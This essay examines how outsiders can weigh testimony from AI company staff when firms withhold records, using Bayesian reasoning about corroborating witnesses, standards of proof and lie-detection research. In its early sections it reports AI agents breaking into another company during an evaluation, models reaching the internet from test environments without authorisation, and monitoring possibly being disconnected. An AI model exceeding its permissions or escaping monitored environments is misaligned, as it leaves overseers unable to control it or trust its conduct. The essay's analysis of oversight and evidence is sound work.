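# Weighing Testimony from AI Company Staff When Outsiders Are Refused Access

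## Why claims by AI company staff are hard to check

William Saunders, a former member of technical staff at OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on September 17, 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that for long periods while he worked there, gaps in OpenAI's internal security meant he or hundreds of other engineers could have stolen its most advanced AI systems, including GPT-4.

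Insider testimony is a statement about a closed organisation by someone who works or worked there. Much of what the public believes about safety at AI companies is based on it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI workers, including Saunders, signed an open letter, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. The letter argued that staff were among the few people able to hold the companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff of the leading companies signed another letter calling for a slowdown, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Members of Congress now quote such people in letters to chief executives.

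An outsider who wanted to check Saunders's claim on the day he made it had few options. One was to read what OpenAI had published about its security. Maginative had listed the main controls that June in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. Several people had to approve each grant of access to unreleased model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), and the company restricted outgoing network traffic. But Saunders had left in February and was describing an earlier period. OpenAI could have published the same description whether or not its security had holes in earlier years, so the description neither supports nor undermines his claim. Corroboration needs evidence from a separate source that is more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false.

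Another option was to ask the company, as senators had already done. *Senate probes OpenAI's safety and governance after whistleblower claims* (DailyAI, 2024) reports that five senators, led by Brian Schatz, sent OpenAI questions in July about its safety practices and employee agreements, with an August deadline. But unlike a subpoena, the letter did not legally require OpenAI to respond, and any answers would come from the company itself.

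The claim pointed to hundreds of possible witnesses, which is unusually helpful, but they also had confidentiality agreements. Access logs, the obvious records to check, would probably be of little help, because they record what people did and a security hole that nobody used leaves no entry. An investigator would need the old permission settings and any internal reports engineers had filed about them, all of which were inside OpenAI.

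None of this counts against Saunders, but a listener that day had only his word, his job history and a general sense of how fast-growing companies treat security. Nine months later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) said it was still unclear whether leading developers had access controls or insider-threat detection for their model weights.

### What is closed, and why

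AI developers use their most capable models internally to write training code, generate training data and run safety tests, sometimes well before release and sometimes without ever releasing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should disclose about this use. Outsiders mostly cannot see the items on the list, which include how long the models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to fool the monitors.

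Claims can also be hard to check because the company doesn't share its records. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a software company, during an evaluation. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs, but its August 31 reply did not include them. Casar (2026) wrote back, still asking how many times models had got onto the internet from test environments without authorisation, whether someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as reports claimed, and how and on what date OpenAI had classified the models under its own scheme for grading dangerous capabilities.

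Outsiders also can't see staff messages or personnel files unless the company releases them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who said publicly that the stated reasons were pretexts. OpenAI denied this and gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns, KJZZ reported. The researchers could not easily respond by publishing internal documents of their own, because OpenAI had accused them of mishandling sensitive information and publishing such documents would have been strong evidence for that charge.

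Companies have real reasons for refusing access. Rivals can infer a developer's plans from how it divides its computing power, and a detailed description of its monitors helps attackers, or a misbehaving model, evade them. Charnock and colleagues accept both points. Executives also fear that visiting evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Privacy is a weaker reason, though it plainly matters for personnel files. Bommasani and colleagues thought it irrelevant to the vast majority of the disclosures they wanted, with training data and detailed usage data as possible exceptions.

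Litigation is one reason companies refuse outsiders access, and the one they are least likely to state publicly. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged some 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Lawyers for a company facing such a suit would presumably advise it to share only what it must.

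A developer embarrassed by its weak safeguards can refuse access by citing trade secrets as easily as a developer with excellent safeguards can. A refusal alone is therefore poor evidence of how good the safeguards are. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies could disclose a good deal with little or no harm to themselves, for instance by publishing what their competitors already know. Refusing to release such information is harder to excuse.

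### What outsiders do get

A system card is a document that a developer writes and publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Because the card accompanies a release, it can omit internal uses unrelated to that release.

Outside evaluators invited by a developer work on terms the developer agrees to. Until recently, they often tested the finished model shortly before launch, a practice Apollo Research criticized in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publishing.

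The Hugging Face break-in led to a deeper investigation, for which two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. In their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is useful, but the investigation covered only June 26 to July 13, and Casar pointed out that agents had been using message boards since May.

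In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups work inside the company for longer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one group's terms. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for further access, may ask for redactions of non-public information, and bars publication of results on models it uses only internally. Transluce may tell the public what it asked for and did not get. Transluce agrees with critics that this is not the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Mother Jones reported the criticism in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

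*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms of Apollo Research's agreement, which bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. So if an engineer at OpenAI's offices told an Apollo researcher the sort of thing Saunders told the Senate, the researcher couldn't publish it until one of those conditions was met. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can at least report that it declined.

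The law provides a third source of information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they have used each model. Charnock and colleagues concede that such reports are hard to verify, since SB 53 does not require an outside evaluation. They still think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That seems right for outright falsehoods, but less so for omissions, which are harder to detect.

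### Five types of claim

Staff claims differ a great deal in what could confirm them, and a single paragraph of testimony often mixes several types.

The easiest claims to check are about **events the speaker saw or took part in**. Balesni wrote that in his exit call someone told him OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. A recording, a note made the same day or another person on the call could confirm that. Wang, whom OpenAI accused of reading an executive's email, said that she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. If she asked in writing, OpenAI has the ticket. But confirming Balesni's account of the call would establish only what someone said in it. OpenAI says the three broke rules on sensitive information, and it could be describing the same conversations with outsiders.

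When staff report **something heard from a colleague**, they are passing on someone else's account. Wang also wrote that the three were "hearing" of vague rumours that people inside the company were now being told about them. To confirm this, someone has to find a person who heard the original conversation, or the message itself. Repeating a claim does not add evidence for it. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, quoted Time magazine quoting an unnamed OpenAI staffer, who said of runaway agents that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". This was still one person's remark, and nothing indicated whether that person had seen the incidents or only heard about them. Blumenthal sensibly asked OpenAI for a list of the incidents.

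When a document backs a claim, the main question is whether the document is authentic. If it is, the honesty of whoever leaked it hardly matters. Former OpenAI staff said that the company made departing employees sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose their vested equity. Vox reported on the practice, and Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision. But while a contract proves what its terms are, it doesn't show how often the company enforced them.

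**Claims about colleagues' beliefs or motives** are much harder to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company's people were "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI first, and OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024). Neither statement contains a fact that an outsider could look up. Balesni's word "pretextual" is also a claim about motive, though evidence on it could exist, such as messages between the managers who made the decision, or other employees who broke the same rule and kept their jobs. Professional inquiries also struggle to establish intent. The United Nations commission on Darfur declined to call the violence there genocide because it lacked evidence of a state policy with genocidal intent, but the International Criminal Court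 later charged Sudan's president with genocide, according to Just Security's *Accountability & North Korea in Light of the Commission of Inquiry's Report*.

The last kind of claim is **a judgement or forecast**. Saunders told the Senate it was plausible that someone could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in as little as three years. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Two years after that testimony, in a letter that Axios obtained for *Scoop* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

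Outsiders can't check a forecast of catastrophe against a log or a second witness, as they could an exit call, because the event hasn't happened yet and has left no traces. Waiting barely helps. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe within a decade at 10%, another says 1%, and the decade passes safely. The first gave that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of only 1.1. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Outsiders can examine the forecaster's record on shorter-term questions and the facts the forecast rests on. If a researcher's 10% depends on something she saw a model do last spring, someone can check whether the model did it.

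### Credibility, reliability and sincerity

People who ask whether a whistleblower is "credible" tend to treat three questions as one. Credibility here means how believable a particular statement is, given its detail, its consistency and its fit with other evidence. Reliability means how trustworthy the source is, which depends on the person's opportunity to know, past record and motives. Sincerity means only that the speaker believes the statement.

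Sincerity and reliability often don't go together. Saunders said he resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions on its own. His resignation is decent evidence that he was sincere, but almost no evidence about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. His reliability also varies by topic. An engineer who worked inside the access controls for three years can describe them better than he can explain why executives did not spend more on fixing them. Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators, so he should know what he told them, but as far as anyone has said, he was not present when his managers decided to dismiss him.

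When a staffer speaks anonymously, readers can weigh the statement but have very little information to judge the source by. An obvious grudge or financial interest makes a source less reliable, but that person may still be telling the truth.

The same questions apply to the company's claims. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. The company was well placed to know, but it also had a strong motive to defend itself, and its public account gave no more checkable detail than its critics' accounts did.

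### How certain is certain enough

Lawyers and investigators rank standards of proof by how certain a body must be before it states something as a finding. The names of the standards vary between countries, but their order is fairly stable.

| Standard | What it asks for | Where it typically applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicion | Some fact pointing that way, more than a hunch | Preliminary questions |
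| Reasonable grounds, or reasonable basis | Reliable, consistent information that would lead a prudent person to believe it | Commissions of inquiry |
| Balance of probabilities | More likely than not | Most civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Some US civil cases, including many fraud claims |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative explanation left | Criminal convictions |

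The right response to a claim depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If F is the harm from acting on a false claim and M is the harm from ignoring a true one, acting does less harm on average when the probability that the claim is true exceeds F / (F + M). That threshold is 10% if ignoring a true claim is nine times as bad as acting on a false one, and 90% if the reverse holds.

Protecting a speaker from dismissal should require relatively little proof. The speaker has to decide whether to talk before anyone has investigated, and a rule that protected only people who later proved right would silence most of those who were only probably right. Protection should depend on whether the speaker had decent reason to believe the claim, even if it is false. The harm from a mistake is that a company keeps or compensates an employee who was wrong.

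Opening an investigation requires a little more evidence, since it takes up people's time and may expose secrets. It can't require proof, because the purpose of an investigation is to find it. According to Just Security, a United Nations panel on the last months of the war in Sri Lanka asked only whether there was a "reasonable basis to believe" that the alleged acts had occurred, and held that such a basis obliged the government to investigate further.

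Publishing a finding is a different matter, especially when it names someone, because a later correction rarely repairs the damage. Inquiries have been inconsistent about naming people. The commission on Kyrgyzstan had the power to name individuals but declined, citing its short timetable and lack of subpoena power. The commission on Syria sealed its list of names. The commission on Guinea published names on "prima facie evidence" without explaining the standard it applied, which raised worries about fairness to the people named.

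The evidence available on September 17, 2024 was enough to justify protecting Saunders for his claim about model theft and, given GPT-4's value to a thief, probably enough to justify an investigation. It was not enough to support a published finding that the security holes had existed, much less one naming the people responsible.

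## Theory: how much a second witness adds

Suppose Ana, an engineer, says her company switched off a monitoring system during a safety test. The company denies it and shares no records. A week later Ben, who also works there, makes the same claim. An outsider can use probability theory to estimate how much Ben's claim adds to the evidence, if they put numbers on a few things that people normally leave vague.

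Bayes' rule is the tool for this, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The figures for Ana, her colleagues and her company are illustrative because nobody has measured how often AI staff make true and false claims of this kind.

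Say the outsider gives the claim a 10% chance before anyone speaks. If the company did switch the system off, Ana would say so with probability 0.8. If it didn't, she would say so anyway with probability 0.2, because she misread a dashboard, misremembers or is lying. Her likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so her statement moves the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. If Ben is equally reliable, reached his view independently and says the same, the odds rise to 16:9, or 64%. A third such colleague, Chloe, would take them to 64:9, or 88%.

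After Ana's testimony alone, the claim is still more likely false than true, even though she is quite a good witness, because the outsider started at 10%. Someone who started at 1% would reach only 14% after hearing both Ana and Ben, and someone who started at 50% would reach 94%. So two people who argue about whether to believe whistleblowers may agree entirely on how reliable the whistleblowers are, and differ only in what they already believed about the company.

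Ben's statement is also a reason to trust Ana more, because it raises the chance that she was right from 31% to 64%, though nobody has learned anything new about her. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, has a similar example in which witnesses report the colour of balls drawn from a box. When a second witness agrees with the first, the probability that the first told the truth rises from 85% to 95%.

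People tend to undervalue this kind of support. In *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2023) asked 60 Americans to imagine managing a business where petty cash had gone missing. One employee, Chris, would report a real theft 95% of the time, and another, Alan, only 15% of the time. Each had a 10% chance of reporting a theft that hadn't happened. Chris's report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, Alan's has 1.5, and the two together have 14.25. Starting from even odds, Chris's report alone should raise belief in a theft to 90%, and both reports should raise it to 93%. But 34 of the 60 participants didn't raise their estimate when Alan backed Chris up, and overall the participants found the pair less convincing than Chris alone. A little of this caution may have been sensible, because the employees could have talked before the manager took their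 separate statements.

### When witnesses share a source

Multiplying Ana's likelihood ratio by Ben's is correct only if the two are conditionally independent. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* has the standard definition. Write A for the claim, and E₁ and E₂ for Ana's and Ben's statements. Then:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A)

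Once we know whether the claim is true, learning that Ana spoke does not change the chance that Ben speaks.

Conditional independence differs from ordinary independence, under which Ana's statement would not help predict what Ben will say. If both are any good at noticing the truth, her statement should make his more likely. In the illustration, the chance that Ben makes the claim rises from 26% to 38% once Ana has made it, only because the claim now looks more probable. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*, show that two testimonies can be independent in the ordinary sense and still be no more trustworthy than one. Conditional independence is enough to make two better than one, though they show that a weaker condition would suffice.

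Suppose Ben read Ana's message and repeated it. He would have done so whether or not she was right, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and belief stays at 31%. If there is a 50% chance that he copied her and a 50% chance that he formed his own view, the chance that he agrees is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. His likelihood ratio is then 1.5, compared with 4 if he had certainly formed his own view, and belief rises only to 40%.

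A shared error can even make a second witness's agreement count against a claim. Suppose Ana and Ben say the company switched a system off. They never discuss it, but both read the same team channel. If the company left the system on, there is a 20% chance that a false rumour appears there and convinces everybody. If the company did switch it off, each of them notices and speaks up independently with probability 0.8. Once Ana has spoken, Ben is certain to agree if the claim is false, because the rumour must have convinced them both, but has only an 80% chance of agreeing if it is true. His agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and lowers belief in the claim from 31% to 26%. If Chloe agrees too, belief falls to 22%.

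| Who has spoken (illustrative figures) | Likelihood ratio of the latest statement | Belief in the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | – | 10% |
| Ana | 4 | 31% |
| Ana and Ben, independent | 4 | 64% |
| Ana, Ben and Chloe, independent | 4 | 88% |
| Ana, and Ben who copied her | 1 | 31% |
| Ana, and Ben who may have copied her (50%) | 1.5 | 40% |
| Ana and Ben, with any false claim coming from one rumour | 0.8 | 26% |

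No real rumour convinces everybody, so the last row is an extreme case, but something like it happens in police line-ups. If one man stands out, witnesses will tend to pick him whether or not he did it, and the more witnesses who unanimously pick him, the more likely it is that the line-up was biased. Ten matching identifications are better evidence than five if the line-up is fair, but can be worse if it is biased. Robbie Taylor's doctoral research examined how mock jurors handle this, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *PhD helps us understand juror decision making and wrongful convictions* (2021).

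In-Mind's *Seeing and Believing* describes the wrongful conviction of a man named Bloodsworth. Five witnesses gave evidence against him, and several of them had seen him in handcuffs on the evening news before they picked him out. The article also cites a review of the trial transcripts of 190 exonerated people, 36% of whom had been identified by more than one eyewitness. These cases show that several witnesses can agree and still be wrong. They don't show how often this happens, because the review left out everyone whom several witnesses identified correctly.

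People on one team at an AI company look at the same dashboards and read the same messages, so if a manager passes on a mistaken story, ten of them may sincerely believe it. A shared grievance can have the same effect without any messages, since people who feel badly treated may all read an ambiguous event the same way. Cournot's nineteenth-century formula for agreeing witnesses, in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (2019 translation), required the causes of one witness's errors to be completely independent of the causes of another's. He also noted that prejudice and party feeling lead witnesses to err without meaning to.

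A good test is to imagine that the claim is false and ask whether Ana's statement would still make Ben's more likely. It probably would if they are engineers who eat lunch together, but probably not if one is an engineer who saw the settings and the other is an accountant who noticed an odd invoice. Outsiders often can't tell which case applies, as with Curveball, the single informant behind much of the intelligence about Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories.

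The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed could each describe their own treatment, and those accounts would be separate observations. Their view that the company's reasons were pretexts should count for less than three separate opinions, since they had presumably discussed it with each other.

### What Cohen required

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen began studying when a second testimony strengthens the first in *How Can One Testimony Corroborate Another?* (Cohen 1976). His conditions are looser than conditional independence. Each testimony must make the claim more probable on its own, and the first must leave some doubt. Ana's testimony must also not make Ben's less likely if the claim is true, or more likely if it is false.

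Once Ana has spoken, Ben's likelihood ratio is the chance that he agrees if the claim is true, divided by the chance that he agrees if it is false. Under Cohen's conditions, Ana's testimony doesn't lower the first chance or raise the second. The ratio is therefore at least as high as it would have been without her, which was already above 1. The team-channel rumour breaks the condition about false claims.

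Cohen's conditions allow some contact between witnesses, which matters for whistleblowing. If the company did switch the system off, Ana's example may give Ben the courage to say so, and the conditions still hold. They fail if her example would also encourage him to speak up when he was mistaken. A public campaign of staff complaints probably does both. Ben would then still corroborate Ana as long as he remained more likely to speak up when the claim is true than when it is false. He would add less than an independent witness if her example raised his chance of speaking up by a larger factor when the claim is false than when it is true. For instance, if that chance rose from 0.8 to 0.9 for a true claim and from 0.2 to 0.4 for a false one, his likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 2.25, and belief in the claim would reach 50% instead of 64%.

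*The corroboration paradox* (2013) compares Cohen's approach with that of another philosopher, John Pollock. The paradox is that two pieces of evidence can each support a claim and yet fail to strengthen each other. Pollock argued that such failures are so improbable that people may assume corroboration until they have a reason not to. That assumption is fair for strangers who see the same car crash, but when witnesses share an employer, a messaging system and possibly a dispute with management, there is already a reason not to assume it.

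Erik Olsson, a philosopher at Lund University, also took Cohen to hold the more surprising view that when witnesses agree, the less probable their claim was at the start, the more probable it is at the end. In the simple case the opposite is true, since a claim that started at 1% rose to 14% and one that started at 10% rose to 64%. Bovens, Fitelson, Hartmann and Snyder defended Cohen, and Olsson answered that their defence failed.

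The idea still has some merit, at least when mistaken witnesses have many wrong answers available. Suppose we know that the company switched off one system, but not which. Ana and Ben each have a 30% chance of knowing, and otherwise each guesses at random. If they name the same system out of five, the chance that they are right is 71%. With a hundred systems, it is 95%, even though each system was much less likely to be the right one at the start, because two guessers would rarely pick the same system out of a hundred. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in a book by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

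### How much a coherent story proves

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement is very unlikely unless the story is true. False witnesses could have told many different stories. Laurence BonJour later argued that the witnesses need no individual credibility at all, as long as they are independent.

Olsson proved that BonJour's stronger claim fails if the witnesses are conditionally independent and neither one's word alone changes the probability of what they report. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out these assumptions. Under them, Ana and Ben each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so their combined ratio is 1 × 1 = 1. Michael Huemer published a similar proof in 1997 but later argued that both assumptions poorly capture what people ordinarily mean by independence and lack of credibility.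 The original assumptions seem more useful for weighing staff testimony, and they mean that an outsider needs some reason to credit each speaker before counting how many there are.

It is harder to say whether a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true when the witnesses are independent and each is somewhat credible. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, give an example where the more coherent set clearly is more likely to be true. Two witnesses report where in Tokyo a body lies, on a map of 100 equal squares. In one version they report squares 41 to 60 and squares 51 to 70, and in another they report 50 to 60 and 51 to 61. Both pairs of reports overlap on the ten squares from 51 to 60, but the second pair agree much more closely. If the witnesses are as reliable as Ana and Ben, the chance that both reports are right is 52% in the first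 version and 63% in the second.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that this doesn't hold in general. They assume independent witnesses who are all equally reliable, better than useless but short of perfect, and each of whom responds only to the fact he or she reports. They also assume that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, and that any two sets of claims can be ranked by it. They then compare two pairs of claims:

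- For the loose pair, the chance beforehand is 20% that both claims are true, 70% that exactly one is, and 10% that neither is.
- For the tight pair, the same chances are 10%, 10% and 80%, so the claims mostly stand or fall together.

If each witness is ten times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, the tight pair ends up more probable than the loose pair (85% against 74%), but if each is only twice as likely, the loose pair ends up more probable (35% against 29%). So whichever pair someone calls more coherent, the other deserves more belief at some level of witness reliability.

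The loose pair started with a higher chance of being wholly true, 20% against 10%, which might explain the reversal. Bovens and Hartmann accept that if two pairs start with the same chance, the more coherent one deserves more belief. With three claims, though, the reversal occurs even when both sets start at 5%. They think their weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked at all.

Olsson reached a similar result by a different route. He considers two independent and individually credible witnesses who say exactly the same thing. He fixes the initial chance that a witness is reliable, lets the starting probability of the claim vary, and allows agreement to change how reliable the witnesses look. In the guessing example, for instance, if each witness has a 30% chance of knowing the answer, agreement on one system out of two is right 78% of the time and agreement on one out of five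 is right 71% of the time. If the chance of knowing is 70%, the order reverses, with 97.0% for two systems and 97.6% for five. Any measure that scores the two agreements differently will therefore rank them wrongly at one of those levels.

These results are less damaging than they sound. Computer simulations by Staffan Angere found that for almost every established measure of coherence, higher coherence usually goes with higher probability. But when AI staff give accounts that fit together, the value of that fit depends on how reliable the speakers are, which is usually in dispute. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, adds that Bovens and Hartmann model unreliable sources as if they answered at random. An employee with a grievance instead errs in one direction, and so do colleagues with the same grievance, so their false stories fit together better than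 random ones would.

### One accuser among a thousand

So far the outsider has chosen Ana in advance and listened to whatever she said, but real whistleblowers choose themselves. If a company has 1,000 staff, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm about monitoring in a given year, the chance that nobody does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 63%. Even if a real lapse were certain to produce an accuser, the likelihood ratio of "someone has come forward" would be at most 1 / 0.63, or about 1.6, which would raise a 10% belief in a lapse to at most 15%. With 3,000 staff, the chance of a false alarm would be 95%, and the existence of an accuser would be almost no evidence of a lapse.

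A lone accuser can even count against the claim. Suppose a real lapse would raise each person's chance of speaking to 0.4%, so that outsiders should expect about four accusers. The chance of exactly one is 7% if the claim is true and 37% if it is false, so a single accuser lowers the odds that the claim is true by a factor of about five.

That calculation assumes that all 1,000 people could have seen the problem. If only ten worked on the monitoring system and the accuser is one of them, the chance of a false alarm from those ten is 1%. If each would report a real lapse with probability 5%, the chance of hearing from at least one is 40%, which makes the likelihood ratio about 40. So the strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether the accuser worked on the system and how many other people did.

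A specific detail can also overcome the selection problem. Suppose Ana gives the exact hours when the system was off, and an outsider later confirms them from a separate record. If a mistaken accuser had a 1 in 100 chance of naming those hours, the whole staff of 1,000 would produce a false alarm with the right hours only about 1% of the time. If a real lapse would produce an accuser with the right hours 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 80 and belief rises from 10% to 90%.

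The detail has to be one that a mistaken or dishonest colleague couldn't have known. Ana can name the monitoring system, her manager and the meeting room, but so could anyone on her team. Those details show that she worked there, which the company probably doesn't dispute.

A precise claim is less probable beforehand than a vague one, but McGrew (2025) argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that a witness loses no credibility when a claim is improbable only because it is specific. The standard example is a fair lottery, where any given winning number is very unlikely, but nobody doubts a newspaper for printing one. An outlandish claim could lower Ana's credibility, but agreement from an independent witness could restore it.

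If outsiders can't check a detail against a record, a second witness may help. Suppose Ana and Ben both mention in passing which night the test took place, and a mistaken employee would pick one of 20 nights at random. If honest witnesses always get the night right, a match multiplies their joint likelihood ratio from 16 to 320, and belief rises from 64% to 97%. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) shows that agreement on such incidental details can raise the probability of a claim even when neither testimony would do so alone, which avoids Olsson's result about worthless witnesses. If Ben got the date from Ana, the match adds nothing. If they give the same wrong date, an investigator should suspect copying, as a teacher would if two exam papers contained the same odd mistake.

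### Silence and refusal

Companies sometimes answer a whistleblower by pointing to all the employees who haven't complained. With the figures used for Ana, a colleague in her position would stay silent with probability 0.2 if the claim were true and 0.8 if it were false, so one colleague's silence would cancel out her testimony.

But few employees speak to the public about anything. Suppose a colleague would speak up with probability 4% if the claim were true and 1% if it were false. Speaking up still has a likelihood ratio of 4, while keeping quiet has a ratio of 0.96 / 0.99, or about 0.97, which barely changes the odds. A hundred silent colleagues would cut the odds by a factor of about 22 if they were independent. They usually aren't, because the same confidentiality agreement and the same fear for their jobs can keep all hundred quiet. So the public silence of the hundreds of engineers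 Saunders mentioned is weak evidence either way. Silence is stronger evidence when someone has asked each person privately and offered protection.

The company's refusal may also support an adverse inference, a conclusion drawn against a party because it withheld evidence it could have produced. Suppose the company would refuse an outside inspection 95% of the time if Ana's claim were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. After Ana's testimony, it raises the probability that her claim is true from 31% to 35%.

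Some people would draw a much stronger inference from a refusal. An innocent company can clear its name by opening its records, and a public accusation gives it a strong reason to do so. If outsiders assumed the worst of any company that refused, the best-run companies would open up to avoid suspicion. The next-best companies would then have to follow, until only those with something serious to hide still refused. If outsiders draw only a weak inference, a guilty company can refuse with almost no penalty.

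Innocent companies also refuse access, to protect their secrets and safeguards or because their lawyers advise it. The argument that good companies would open up works only if opening up has few drawbacks and the inspection would reliably clear them. Neither is true of a general search through an AI developer's systems. A regulator may still have good reason to penalise refusals in order to encourage openness, even when the evidence doesn't support believing that the company is guilty.

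Much of this disagreement would disappear if outsiders asked for something narrower. The 80% figure is high because a full inspection is burdensome for an innocent company. If outsiders asked only for the monitoring system's settings on one night, with unrelated material blacked out, an innocent company might refuse 30% of the time and a guilty one 90%. The likelihood ratio would be 3, and a refusal would raise the probability of guilt from 31% to 57%. A request for the IT ticket in Wang's dispute with OpenAI would be similarly narrow.

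Repeated refusals need the same care as repeated testimony. If a company refuses everyone as a matter of policy, its tenth refusal adds nothing to its first, and if it adopted the policy before anyone accused it of anything, outsiders learn very little even from the first. They learn more when a company answers nine questions in detail and skips the tenth.

Even a high probability may not justify a finding against a particular company. Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can tell whether a given spectator paid. The probability that he didn't is 0.501, which on a purely mathematical view of proof would entitle the organisers to win a civil case against him. Most people find that unjust, because none of the evidence is about him in particular. Suppose that 60% of companies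 that refused a certain request had broken the rules. A regulator could reasonably use that figure to decide which companies to investigate first, but it would need evidence about a particular company before announcing that the company had broken the rules.

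## Experiments: telling true accounts from false ones

Watching Ana speak would probably be a poor way to judge whether she is telling the truth about the monitoring system. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgment by asking some people to lie and others to tell the truth, then asking strangers to say which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people without training or equipment judged statements by 4,435 speakers. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, partly because they tended to believe people.

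A listener's impression of honesty is very weak evidence, because listeners believe 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. The impression that Ana is honest therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, and someone who thought honesty and lying equally likely should move only from 50% to about 54%.

Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and other professionals assessed the same statements as ordinary people. The professionals did no better. Natural talent seems rare. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* is the same pair's analysis of 12,704 people, whose skill at detecting lies differed negligibly. So a senator who has questioned hundreds of witnesses has no special ability to know which of them were honest.

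Bond and DePaulo point out that people's average ability to tell lies from truths looks small but is a larger effect than 60% of those that social psychologists study. Brennen and Magnussen (2022) reply in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* that a weak effect may be enough to support a theory, but an investigator has to decide about one person. That seems right, and it also applies to anyone deciding whether to believe a whistleblower.

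### Why confidence and demeanour mislead

People across the world expect liars to avoid eye contact, fidget and look nervous. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* cites a review of 158 possible signs of lying. Nearly 75% had no relation to lying, and most of the rest were only weakly related to it.

Bond and DePaulo think that people picture a liar as someone tormented by guilt. Most liars feel little guilt, while an honest person with a lot at stake may look tormented because she fears nobody will believe her. Judges watching silent video believed 54% of speakers who had little motivation to be believed, but only 47% of those who were motivated. Motivation made no difference to how truthful speakers sounded. A whistleblower who has risked her career to testify is highly motivated to be believed, so she may look less honest than she is.

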